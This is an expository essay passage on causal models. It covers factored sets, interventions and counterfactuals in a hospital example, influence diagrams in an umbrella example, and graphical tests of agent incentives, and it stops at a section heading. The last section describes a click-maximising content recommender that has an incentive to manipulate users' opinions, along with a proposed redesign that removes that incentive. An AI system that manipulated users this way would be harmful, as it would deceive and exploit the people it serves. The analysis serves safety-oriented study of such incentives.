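A decidable problem could still take far too long to solve. For four possible observations, there are 15³ = 3,375 statements of the form "A is independent of B given C". For eight, there are about 71 billion. The number of models grows even faster. With three binary factors, there are 65,536 functions to the four observations, and with five there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

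Lee and Spekkens faced a similar gap in their own problem. They catalogued the sets of distributions that models with up to four hidden bits can produce. Many models with five hidden bits produced no new sets, but they could not prove that the catalogue was complete. Their algebraic method also relies on a calculation that needs exponential memory in the worst case, and they doubt that it will scale to more variables.

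Peters and colleagues came closest to an experimental test of this kind of inference. They simulated 3,000 random cyclic models, whose variables had three or five values, and drew 2,000 observations from each. Their algorithm found the right direction in about 95 percent of cases and made no choice in the rest. All the models satisfied the method's assumption.

The results on real data were less clear. With data on 1,000 abalone, a kind of sea snail, the algorithm correctly inferred that sex affects length, diameter and height, and not the reverse (infants counted as a third sex). But as Peters and colleagues added more of the 4,177 animals, it eventually rejected the correct model too. For the month and the daily temperature in a German town, 1,000 observations were enough to reject both directions. In each case the evidence against the true direction built up more slowly, and Peters and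 colleagues suggest preferring that direction for this reason. An orthogonality database cannot record this difference in degree, because a statement is either on a list or not.

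## A treatment, age and recovery: what happens to interventions and counterfactuals

Knowing that one variable comes before another is not enough to predict what happens when somebody changes the first. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are old and half are young. Doctors treat 80 percent of the old patients and 20 percent of the young ones, with these recovery rates:

| Age | Treated | Untreated |
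|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Old | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The network has arrows from age to treatment, from age to recovery and from treatment to recovery. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.3 at either age. But most treated patients are old and most untreated patients are young, so the overall rates are much closer together:

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=0.58,\qquad 0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.6=0.52.$$

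If the doctors treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be old, and the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If they treated nobody, it would be 0.40.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. The distribution after the intervention follows from his truncated formula, which Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, builds into the definition of a causal model. The formula keeps the network's product but leaves out the terms for the nodes in X:

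$$P_{do(X=x)}(v)=\prod_{i\notin X}P(v_i\mid\text{the values of the parents of node }i).$$

This applies to every combination of values v that agrees with x, and all other combinations get probability zero. For the hospital, the product is P(age) × P(recovery | age, treated). Conditioning on treatment would replace P(age) with P(age | treated), which is why it gives 0.58 instead of 0.70.

### Setting every factor of a node

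With one factor per row of each table, the network becomes a factored set model with seven binary factors and 128 points.

| Factor | Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is the patient old? | 0.5 |
| T₁ | Will the doctors treat the patient if old? | 0.8 |
| T₀ | Will the doctors treat the patient if young? | 0.2 |
| R₁₁ | Will the patient recover if old and treated? | 0.5 |
| R₁₀ | Will the patient recover if old and untreated? | 0.2 |
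| R₀₁ | Will the patient recover if young and treated? | 0.9 |
| R₀₀ | Will the patient recover if young and untreated? | 0.6 |

To treat everyone, we set both T₁ and T₀ to "yes" and leave the other five factors alone. This gives a recovery rate of 0.70, and setting both to "no" gives 0.40. The same method reproduces the truncated formula for any network, because fixing all of a node's factors to the same answer makes the node's term in the product 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, and leaves the remaining terms unchanged. Setting T₁ to "yes" and T₀ to "no" treats only the old, which gives a recovery rate of 0.55.

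In the factored set, observing a treatment and imposing one correspond to different events. The patient receives treatment at 64 of the 128 points, but T₁ and T₀ are both "yes" at only 32 of them. Because the factors are independent, conditioning on T₁ and T₀ both being "yes" has the same effect as setting them to "yes". According to the model, the doctors would treat 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of patients whichever age they had, and 70 percent of this group recover. We cannot identify this group from hospital records, since each patient has only one age.

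This method requires knowing that T₁ and T₀ belong to treatment. In the construction by Garrabrant and colleagues, the label of each factor names its node. A factored set model in general has no such labels, only factors and a function to the observations, and the paper does not define interventions. We could restore the labels from a list of the node variables alone. A node's own factors are those in its history but not in the history of any node strictly before it. For example, the history of treatment is {A, T₁, T₀}, and removing the history of age leaves T₁ and T₀.

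Without such a list, "set this variable" can be ambiguous or even impossible. In the two-factor model of a bit X and its noisy copy Y, the other factor, V, determines whether they differ. If we set Y to 1 by changing only V, X is still 1 with probability 0.3. If we change only X, it is 1 with probability 0.9. If Y were a node with parents X and V, Pearl's operator would set Y to 1 without changing either parent, but no point of the set has X = 0, V = 0 and Y = 1. Beckers notes that assuming that every intervention is well-defined rules out logical relations between the variables, but Garrabrant's theory is meant for variables that have such relations.

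### Chimera functions and counterfactability

Garrabrant has an operation of his own that doesn't require nodes. Given two points s and t and a set of factors C, the chimera function

$$\chi_C(s,t)$$

returns the point that has the answers of s for the factors in C and the answers of t for all the others. There is always exactly one such point. Garrabrant describes the operation as surgery that starts with t and changes the factors in C to match s.

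Let t be an old patient who received the treatment and recovered, but whose answer to R₁₀ is "no". Let s be any point where T₁ and T₀ are both "no", and let C contain these two factors. Then the chimera is the same patient without the treatment, who does not recover.

This works for a set of factors, but we usually want to change a variable. We can copy the variable's whole history from a donor point where it has the desired value, but the result may depend on which donor we choose. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history, so that the choice of donor doesn't matter. Age is counterfactable because its history is just A. Treatment is not, because four of the eight combinations of answers in its history lead to treatment. Copying the history of treatment also copies the donor's age. For a patient chosen at random, the probability of recovery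 after the surgery is 0.5 if the donor is old and 0.9 if the donor is young. If we choose the donor at random from the treated patients, it is 0.58, the observed recovery rate among treated patients.

Garrabrant also defines a weaker condition: X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, W is structurally independent of all the factors in X's history taken together. The choice of donor then doesn't affect W, though it may affect other things. In the chain from rain to wet grass to a slippery path, wet grass is counterfactable relative to slipperiness, because once we know that the grass is wet, what made it wet doesn't affect how slippery the path is. Treatment is not counterfactable relative to recovery, because age is in treatment's history and still affects recovery among the treated.

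Pearl's operator is still defined here because the graph specifies which part of the history to leave unchanged. The operator changes T₁ and T₀ but not A. In Garrabrant's terms, this is surgery on the pair (T₁, T₀), which is counterfactable. He explains cases like treatment by saying that the variable is too coarse to specify all the effects of changing it. "Treated" could mean that the patient is old and the doctors treat old patients, or that the doctors would treat this patient at any age.

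If a node is counterfactable relative to an outcome, observing the node and setting it give the same probabilities for the outcome, provided the model gives the relevant answers positive probability. This happens in a randomised trial, where a single coin toss replaces T₁ and T₀. The converse is false. If T₁ and T₀ each had probability 0.5, the observed recovery rates would also be 0.70 and 0.40, but treatment would still not be counterfactable relative to recovery, because histories do not depend on probabilities.

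### Back-door adjustment and the do-calculus

The hospital can find the rate of 0.70 from its records without treating everyone. It takes the recovery rate of treated patients in each age group and averages the two rates, weighting each by that group's share of the whole population. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, this adjustment is valid if the variables adjusted for include no descendants of the treatment and block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path is treatment ← age → recovery, and age blocks it.

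In the factored set, we can justify the adjustment with a single independence. Define "recovery if treated" as the answer to R₁₁ for an old patient and to R₀₁ for a young one. Nobody observes this variable for untreated patients, but it is a function on the set and therefore has a history, {A, R₁₁, R₀₁}. This overlaps with the history of treatment. For old patients, however, the history of treatment is {T₁} and the history of recovery if treated is {R₁₁}. For young patients, they are {T₀} and {R₀₁}. Given age, the two variables are structurally independent, so

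$$P(\text{recovery if treated})=\sum_a P(a)\,P(\text{recovery}\mid a,\text{treated}).$$

The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain a do. They let us add or drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, and add or drop an intervention. Each rule requires a d-separation in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed. We can translate each altered graph into its own factored set model, where structural independence agrees with d-separation, so the rules still hold for the nodes of a translated network. But removing an arrow has no obvious meaning for an arbitrary function on a factored set, and neither of Garrabrant's papers gives comparable rules for such functions.

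Translation does not make up for missing data either. Suppose the hospital had lost its records of age. It would know that 29 percent of all patients were treated and recovered, but not how many of the untreated half would have recovered with treatment. Without further assumptions, the recovery rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 29 to 79 percent.

### Patients who recover only if treated

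The difference between 0.70 and 0.40 is a net effect. It would be the same if treatment helped 30 percent of patients and harmed nobody, or if it helped 45 percent and prevented 15 percent from recovering. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment.

We can answer counterfactual questions with a structural causal model, in which independent background variables and fixed functions determine everything else. We update the probabilities of the background variables on what actually happened, replace the functions of the variables we want to change, and recompute the rest. The translated factored set is a structural causal model whose background variables are the factors.

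The same steps do not work on the network itself if we update only its root nodes. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, note that Pearl once said they would and that Beckers showed otherwise, and they give a small counterexample. The hospital example is another. If a patient was treated and recovered, the claim that this patient would have recovered if treated must have probability 1. But if we update the patient's age and then use the table for recovery, the probability is only 0.62.

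In the factored set model, the share of patients who recover only if treated is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 among the young and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 among the old, so it is 0.38 overall. The network only bounds this share. If a group's recovery rates are p₁ with treatment and p₀ without, the share is at least p₁ − p₀ and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. This gives a range of 0.3 to 0.4 for the young, 0.3 to 0.5 for the old and 0.30 to 0.45 for everyone.

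| Patients who would recover | Lowest benefit | Seven factors | Highest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Only if treated | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Only if untreated | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| In neither case | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

In every column, 70 percent recover with treatment and 40 percent without it, so no randomised trial, however large, could distinguish the columns.

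The figure of 0.38 depends on making the outcomes with and without treatment separate factors. This implies that, among patients of the same age, recovering with treatment is no evidence about whether the patient would have recovered without it. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered untreated is then 0.68, while the network is consistent with any value from 0.52 to 0.83. Where the true value lies in that range could matter to a lawyer trying to show that the treatment caused the recovery.

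For real patients, the assumption is doubtful, because people in good general health probably do better with or without treatment. Suppose patients' health scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a patient recovers if their score exceeds a threshold that depends on age and treatment. Treatment lowers the threshold by 0.3, so it harms no one, and exactly 30 percent of patients recover only if treated. This mechanism fits the network, but the model with seven independent factors rules it out.

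### One factor per node

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; written in 1994) avoids this assumption by giving each node a single background variable, whose values are functions from the settings of the node's parents to the values of the node. These are called response functions. Recovery has 16 of them, because each of the four combinations of age and treatment can lead to recovery or not. Treatment has four, and age, which has no parents, has two.

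This makes 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 points, as before. The two models have the same points, because the four answers about recovery in the first model together specify one response function in the second. Only the factorization differs. A product distribution with seven factors has seven free parameters, while one with three factors has 1 + 3 + 15 = 19. The recovery factor can have any distribution over its 16 functions that gives the right four recovery rates. This still allows all three columns of the table, and so any value from 0.30 to 0.45.

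Beckers shows that the version with separate outcomes is equivalent to one particular choice of probabilities for the response functions, in which each function's probability is the product of the table entries for its values. Influence diagrams can also include response functions, as the mapping variables in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*.

Interventions have the same effects in both factored set models. In the model with three factors, treating everyone means setting the treatment factor to the function that gives "treated" at either age, and the recovery rate is again 0.70. Back-door adjustment still works because, given age, the history of recovery if treated is disjoint from the history of treatment.

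The two models also agree about independences among the observed variables, for any network. This follows from the soundness and completeness theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, because both models fit every distribution that factorizes over the graph and no others. The hospital network has no such independences, since an arrow joins every pair of nodes. The models differ about variables that nobody can observe together, such as recovery if treated and recovery if untreated. These are structurally independent given age in the model with seven factors, but not in the model with three.

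### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Whether the aspirin stopped a headache is a question about imagining, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the layers in terms of potential outcomes, such as recovery if treated and recovery if untreated. The rates of 0.70 and 0.40 each concern one of these outcomes, while the share who recover only if treated concerns both at once.

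Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022, showing that a lower layer almost never determines a higher one. A structural causal model's higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem as the claim that the models for which this happens have measure zero.

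If the hospital example used blood pressure measured after treatment in place of age, with all the observed probabilities unchanged, the arrow would run from treatment to blood pressure. A change in blood pressure would then be one of the ways treatment affects recovery, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.58 instead of 0.70. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), without causal assumptions, observed probabilities are never enough to determine the effects of all interventions. In the network, the arrow directions supply those assumptions.

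The network's arrows and tables determine the result of every intervention on its nodes, but they contain no information about how outcomes under different interventions are jointly distributed. By the theorem, this is normally not enough to determine counterfactuals, and the table of patients shows models with the same graph that give different answers. Balke and Pearl likewise conclude that conditional probabilities don't give a unique answer without some information about the mechanisms behind them.

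There are exceptions, as *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) points out. In the hospital, we can calculate how close we are to one. For each age group, the width of the range is

$$\min(p_1,\;1-p_1,\;p_0,\;1-p_0),$$

which is 0.1 for the young and 0.2 for the old. The width is zero only if one of the recovery rates is 0 or 1. If untreated patients never recovered, for example, everyone who recovered with treatment would be someone who recovers only if treated, and the network would determine their share exactly.

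### When separate outcomes are the right model

Galhotra and Halpern prove that assuming separate, independent outcomes gives every counterfactual formula a unique probability. They consider the assumption reasonable when we can observe all the parents of a variable and these screen it off from everything else. The hospital would meet this condition if age and treatment were the only causes of recovery and any remaining variation were pure chance.

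An example that Beckers takes from Gelman and Mikhaeil is closer to this ideal. Someone plays Russian roulette with a gun that has either six or seven chambers, one of them loaded, and spins the cylinder before firing. (Beckers gives 1/6 and 1/7 as the probabilities of survival, but they are the probabilities of death.) If the spin is truly unpredictable, surviving with the six-chamber gun gives no information about what would have happened with the seven-chamber gun, so a player who survived would still have had a 1/7 chance of dying with the seven-chamber gun.

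Pearl would say that there is a true distribution over response functions even in such cases, though we may not know it. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that this view assumes determinism, because it implies that someone who knew enough about a patient could predict the outcome of either treatment with certainty. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the required variables need not exist, and argues that they can fail to exist even in a deterministic world.

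A three-state version of his argument fits well with factored sets. Suppose a machine is in state 1, 2 or 3, each of which is a single indivisible property, and a display shows the state. We record only whether the machine is in state 1. If it isn't, our record leaves open whether the display shows 2 or 3. To remove this uncertainty with response functions, we need a second variable that can take each of its values whatever we recorded. But a product of two variables with at least two values each has at least four points, and there are only three states, so state 1 would have to appear twice. The two copies would differ only in what the display would have shown if the machine had not been in state 1. Beckers considers such a distinction purely formal.

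Beckers solves this by making the unrealised outcomes independent of the actual one, which gives the same share of 0.38 as the seven factors. He limits the method to models that include all the relevant causes, and acknowledges that this may be very hard to establish in practice. It is easier for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. A simulated hospital that drew a fresh random number for every combination of age and treatment would satisfy the assumption by design.

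## An umbrella and a forecast: adding decisions and utilities to a graph

An intervention sets a variable from outside a model, and the model does not need to represent who sets it or why. An influence diagram represents the choice, what the agent knows when it chooses, and how good each outcome would be.

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node is a variable with a table of probabilities given its parents, as in a Bayesian network. A decision node has a list of options but no table, because the choice is up to the agent. A utility node has a number for each setting of its parents. The arrows into a decision node, called information links, come from whatever the agent observes before it chooses.

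*Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013; originally 1992) uses the example of someone who hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella to work. Arrows run from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the umbrella, and from both the weather and the umbrella to the payoff. No arrow runs from the weather to the umbrella, because the person chooses before seeing the weather. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, the forecast is right 80 percent of the time whether or not it rains, and the payoffs are as follows.

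| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 70 | 80 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 |

A policy π gives the probability of each choice d for each forecast f. Together with the tables for the weather w and the forecast, it determines a joint distribution, and so an expected utility:

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{w,f,d}P(w)\,P(f\mid w)\,\pi(d\mid f)\,u(w,d).$$

If a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximizes the expected value of their sum.

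To find the best policy, we can treat each forecast separately. The last two columns give the expected payoff of each choice.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability of rain given it | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.38 | 0.63 | 73.7 | 36.8 |
| Dry | 0.62 | 0.10 | 79.0 | 90.3 |

The agent should take the umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leave it otherwise. This policy has an expected utility of 28 + 56 = 84. Always taking the umbrella yields 77, never taking it yields 70, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests yields 63. Without a forecast, the agent could only take the umbrella, leave it, or choose at random, so the best it could do is 77.

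### When the arrows are causal

To compare these policies, we need only the joint probabilities of the weather and the forecast, so the arrow between them could point either way. If the arrow ran from the forecast to the weather, with the probabilities in the second table, all four policies would have the same expected utilities as before.

The arrow's direction matters if someone tampers with the forecast so that it is always "dry". An agent with the best policy then leaves the umbrella at home every day. With the original arrow, the probability of rain is still 0.30, and the expected utility is 70. With the reversed arrow, the tampering would reduce the probability of rain to 0.10, and the expected utility would be 90.3.

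*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines a causal influence diagram as one in which every arrow represents a causal relationship, which rules out the reversed diagram. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; originally from 1994) gave the name an earlier, weaker meaning, in which a diagram is causal if no decision can change a node's value once its parents' values are fixed. The reversed diagram meets this condition because the umbrella decision affects neither the forecast nor the weather.

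*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the structural version a structural causal influence model. It is a structural causal model in which the decision has no function until a policy supplies one. The decision's background variable allows the agent to choose at random. The paper credits the idea to Dawid. Like any structural causal model, a structural causal influence model determines counterfactuals that the tables leave open, such as whether a dry forecast on a rainy day would still have been dry if the day had been dry.

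### Two translations into a Bayesian network

The simplest translation fixes a policy and uses it as the decision node's table. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, with the payoff as one more variable, and we can use it to predict what happens if the agent follows that policy. Under the best policy, the payoff is 100 on 56 percent of days, 80 on 14 percent, 70 on 24 percent and 0 on 6 percent.

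This network contains no information about how the agent would adapt. If the forecasters accidentally swapped their two messages, the agent in the network would still take the umbrella after a rain forecast, with an expected utility of 63. An agent that knew about the swap and chose again would reverse its policy and raise its expected utility to 84.

The network is also not a perfect map. Given the forecast, the agent's choice is fixed, so it is independent of the payoff even though an arrow joins them. The same is true of any pure policy (one that never chooses at random). Some pure policy is always optimal, so solving an influence diagram tends to produce the kind of table that is negligible under Meek's theorem.

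The second translation keeps the decision open. In *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2013; written in 1988), the utility node becomes a binary chance node U, and the utilities become its probabilities:

$$P(U=1\mid w,d)=\frac{u(w,d)-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}.$$

In the umbrella example, the payoffs range from 0 to 100, so the four probabilities are 0.7, 0.8, 0 and 1. The expected utility of any policy is then 100 times the probability that U = 1.

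Cooper also turns the decision into a chance node by removing its information links and giving each option an arbitrary positive probability. To choose after a rain forecast, we condition on the forecast and on each option in turn. U = 1 has probability 0.737 if the agent takes the umbrella and 0.368 if it doesn't, which agrees with the expected payoffs of 73.7 and 36.8. The arbitrary probabilities have no effect, because we always condition on the option. Cooper designed the method so that any program for Bayesian networks, including an approximate one, could solve influence diagrams.

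Shachter and Peot keep the information links and make all the options equally likely, whatever the agent observes. They then condition on U = 1 and pick the most probable option for each observation. This may look like wishful thinking, but by Bayes' rule

$$P(d\mid U=1,f)=\frac{P(U=1\mid d,f)\,P(d\mid f)}{P(U=1\mid f)}.$$

For a given forecast, P(d | f) is the same for every option, so the option most probable given U = 1 also has the highest expected utility. Given U = 1, the probability of having taken the umbrella is 2/3 after a rain forecast and 0.47 after a dry one, so the method gives the right policy, which is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rain.

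The equal probabilities are essential here. If the probability of leaving the umbrella after a rain forecast were 90 percent, leaving it would also be the more probable choice given U = 1, with unnormalized probabilities of 0.126 for leaving it and 0.028 for taking it.

Other conclusions from the same calculation would be wrong. An agent that took the umbrella with probabilities 2/3 and 0.47 would have an expected utility of about 76, which is lower than if it always took the umbrella. Conditioning on U = 1 also reduces the probability of rain from 0.3 to 1/7, although the actual chance of rain is still 0.3. And the probability that the agent takes the umbrella is not a prediction in either method, because it comes from a table that the modeller made up.

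The rescaling takes an extra step when there are several utility nodes. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, a 1998 paper (Zhang, 2013), converts each node separately, then multiplies each probability by that node's maximum before adding them. Suppose we split the umbrella payoffs into comfort and the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella. Comfort is 0 in the rain without an umbrella, 90 in the rain with one, and 100 in dry weather. Carrying the umbrella subtracts 20. To avoid negative numbers, we can add 20 to the second part without changing which policy is best. It is then 0 for taking the umbrella and 20 for leaving it.

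After a rain forecast, the two probabilities are 0.94 and 0 for taking the umbrella, and 0.37 and 1 for leaving it. Multiplying the first by 100 and the second by 20 gives totals of 93.7 and 56.8, so taking the umbrella is better. Without these weights, the totals would be 0.94 and 1.37, and the agent would leave it at home. (The weights are in Zhang's equations but missing from the last step of his written procedure.)

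### The agent's choice as two factors

We can turn the diagram into a factored set model using the construction by Garrabrant and colleagues, which has one factor per row of each table. The decision has no table, but we can treat each of the two forecasts as a row, which gives the decision two factors.

| Factor | Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| W | Does it rain? | 0.3 |
| F₁ | Will the forecast be for rain if it is going to rain? | 0.8 |
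| F₀ | Will the forecast be for rain if it is going to stay dry? | 0.2 |
| D₁ | Will the agent take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain? | a |
| D₀ | Will the agent take the umbrella if the forecast is for dry weather? | b |

The set has 32 points. The agent chooses a and b, and its four pure policies are the four ways of answering D₁ and D₀. With the other three factors at their given probabilities, the expected utility is

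$$EU=70+14a-7b.$$

It is highest at a = 1 and b = 0, the policy worth 84. The formula is linear in each probability, so choosing at random can't do better than the best pure policy. We could also merge D₁ and D₀ into one factor with four answers, a response function for the agent. This would add nothing here, because the agent receives only one forecast and so uses only one of D₁ and D₀.

The model preserves the information link in how it computes the choice. The agent uses D₁ after a rain forecast and D₀ after a dry one, whatever the weather will be, so no setting of these two factors lets the agent respond to the weather directly.

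The arrow from the umbrella to the payoff is harder to recover. The payoff is an exact function of the weather and the umbrella, so it needs no factors of its own. The payoff and the umbrella both have all five factors in their histories, so neither is strictly before the other in structural time, although the agent chooses before receiving the payoff. If we replaced the payoff with Cooper's binary node, that node would have four factors of its own, one for each combination of weather and choice, and would come strictly after the umbrella.

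### What has to be added by hand

Garrabrant and colleagues define their models without decisions or utilities, so a factored set alone does not record that the agent controls D₁ and D₀. Suppose these two factors are fixed at the best policy and someone else controls one of the other variables. Someone who controlled F₁ and F₀ could raise the expected payoff to 91 by making the forecast always right, while someone who controlled W could raise it to 96 by keeping the weather dry. The set, the factors and the payoffs are the same in each case, but the optimization problem is different.

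With a list of the node variables, we could work out that D₁ and D₀ are the umbrella's own factors, as with the treatment factors in the hospital. But we still could not tell that the umbrella is a decision and the forecast is not.

The factored set model also lacks the utility scale. In Garrabrant's original theory, a variable is a partition of the set. The payoff divides the 32 points into four groups of eight, with payoffs of 0, 70, 80 and 100. The partition shows which points have equal payoffs but not which group is best. Replacing every payoff u with 100 − u would leave the partition unchanged, so an agent that maximizes the payoff has the same factored set model as one that minimizes it. The maximizer would choose the policy worth 84, and the minimizer would choose the policy worth 63.

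In the 2024 version a variable is a function, so its values can be numbers. However, histories, structural independence and structural time still depend only on which points share a value, so none of them can distinguish the two agents.

The model needs the utilities themselves, not just the order of the payoffs. Suppose that taking the umbrella in the rain paid 10 instead of 70. The order of the four outcomes would be the same, but after a rain forecast, taking the umbrella would contribute 13.6 to the expected utility and leaving it 14. The best policy would then be never to take it. The zero and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the umbrella, we can fix the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which leaves two numbers to specify, 0.7 and 0.8.

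Cooper's transformation can store these two numbers in the product distribution as probabilities of factors. But the partition into U = 1 and U = 0 is symmetrical, so someone still has to specify that U = 1 is the good outcome.

The translation preserves the expected utility of every policy in any finite influence diagram with one decision, if we mark the agent's factors and supply the utilities. Setting the marked factors' probabilities according to a policy has the same effect as using that policy as the decision's table, so the construction for Bayesian networks gives the right joint distribution.

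### Howard canonical form

Decision analysts had already developed a form of influence diagram in which all the uncertainty is in variables that the decisions do not affect. A diagram is in this form, called Howard canonical form after Ronald Howard, if it is causal in Heckerman and Shachter's sense and every chance node that descends from a decision is an exact function of its parents. The umbrella diagram is in this form because the decision affects only the payoff, which is an exact function of the weather and the decision.

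In an ordinary influence diagram of the decision whether to smoke, an arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer, and a table gives the probability of cancer for smokers and non-smokers. Canonical form adds a mapping variable, whose four possible values are the response functions from smoking to cancer. Together, the decision and the mapping variable determine whether the person gets cancer.

This takes three independent probabilities instead of two. (Heckerman and Shachter count only one for the ordinary diagram, but *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, their 1995 paper, correctly counts two for a diagram of the same shape.) The extra probability describes how the outcomes with and without smoking are correlated, so it doesn't affect the choice.

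Howard introduced the form to calculate the value of information, which is how much better an agent could do if it learned something before choosing. People can't observe whether smoking will cause their cancer before deciding whether to smoke, but a laboratory test might show how susceptible their lung tissue is to smoke, which is evidence about the mapping variable. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) notes that mapping variables generally can't be fully observed. Their value of information is still useful because it is an upper limit on what any such test is worth.

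*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* calls a variable unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would have the same value whatever the agent chose. Such a variable is independent of the decision, but a variable can also be independent of the decision and still respond to it. For example, someone who bets on a fair coin wins with probability 1/2 whichever side they choose, even though changing the bet would always change the result. An ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin therefore needs no arrow from the bet to winning. That diagram is enough to choose a bet, but someone who lost by betting on heads could not use it to work out that tails would have won.

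In a factored set model, the bet and the coin are separate factors, and both are in the history of winning. If every point of the set is possible and we have marked the agent's factors, a variable is unresponsive exactly when its history contains none of them. We can therefore tell from the history that winning is responsive to the bet, which we could not tell from the probabilities alone.

We can also use canonical form to turn a causal Bayesian network into an influence diagram. For each variable, we add a decision whose options are to set the variable to one of its values or to do nothing. We then add a mapping variable that specifies how the original variable responds to its parents and the decision. If the mapping variables are independent, the result is Pearl's structural causal model.

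Canonical form doesn't require that independence, which is its main difference from a factored set. In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a doctor recommends a treatment, the patient may or may not take it, and the patient may or may not recover. One mapping variable describes whether the patient would comply, do the opposite, always take the treatment or never take it. Another describes whether the patient would recover only with the treatment, only without it, in both cases or in neither. Both variables may depend on the patient's genes. The simplest version has two genotypes, and the mapping variables are independent given the genotype.

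Leaving aside the recommendation, which the doctor chooses, there are at least three ways to factor this example:

| Factors | Points | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One per row of the original tables | 2⁹ = 512 | 9 |
| The genotype, and each mapping variable once per genotype | 2 × 4⁴ = 512 | 13 |
| One response function per node | 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 | 31 |

We get the second row by putting the diagram in canonical form and then translating it row by row. As with the two models of the hospital, the three models imply the same effects of the doctor's recommendation but differ in which counterfactual answers are independent. The paper itself compares 13 with 31 to argue that canonical form can be more compact than Pearl's structural equations.

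The mapping variable for recovery also requires an assumption about which decisions are available. If a patient would take the treatment whatever the doctor recommended, changing the recommendation would not show whether they would recover without it. In this framework, whether they would recover without it is well-defined only if the model includes another decision that could directly prevent the patient from taking the treatment. The row-by-row factored set includes an answer for every patient, whether or not such a decision exists.

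## A weak forecast and a content recommender: which theorems about incentives survive

The graph of an influence diagram can show what an agent might want to know or influence before anyone fills in probabilities or utilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give four graphical tests for this in diagrams with one decision. One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a user to get as many clicks as possible.

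The influence diagram for the content recommender has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, and the system observes this model before it chooses the posts. The original opinions and the posts both affect the "influenced opinions", which are the opinions the user ends up with. The utility is the number of clicks, which depends on the posts and the influenced opinions.

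### Four tests for one decision

The tests rely on d-separation. An observation is requisite unless the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. The reduced graph omits the arrows from non-requisite observations to the decision.

| Notion | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X before it chooses | X is requisite once we add an arrow from X to the decision |
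| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X could change the choice | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could do better if it also decided how X depends on its parents | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on X matters to the utility | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node |

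If a graph passes a test, some model on that graph has the property. If it fails, no model does.

In the recommender, the model of opinions is requisite because, given the posts, a path is open from the model back to the original opinions and then through the influenced opinions to clicks. The reduced graph is therefore the same as the full one.

| Variable | Information | Response | Control | Instrumental control |
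|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

Value of information is undefined for the last two variables because an arrow from either of them to the posts would create a cycle. Whether a variable has value of information also depends on what else the system observes. If the system could see the original opinions directly, the model of them would no longer be requisite.

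The system would benefit from choosing the user's original opinions, but the posts come too late to affect them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced a narrower notion of control to exclude such cases. A chess program, for example, would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

To stop the system from manipulating users, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. No path then runs from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. The original opinions lose their value of information, because the system already observes the model that determines the predictions. They keep their response incentive, since they still affect the model and so the choice of posts.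 The redesign only works if the model predicts what the original user would click, not what a user whose opinions earlier posts have changed would click.

### What the definitions require

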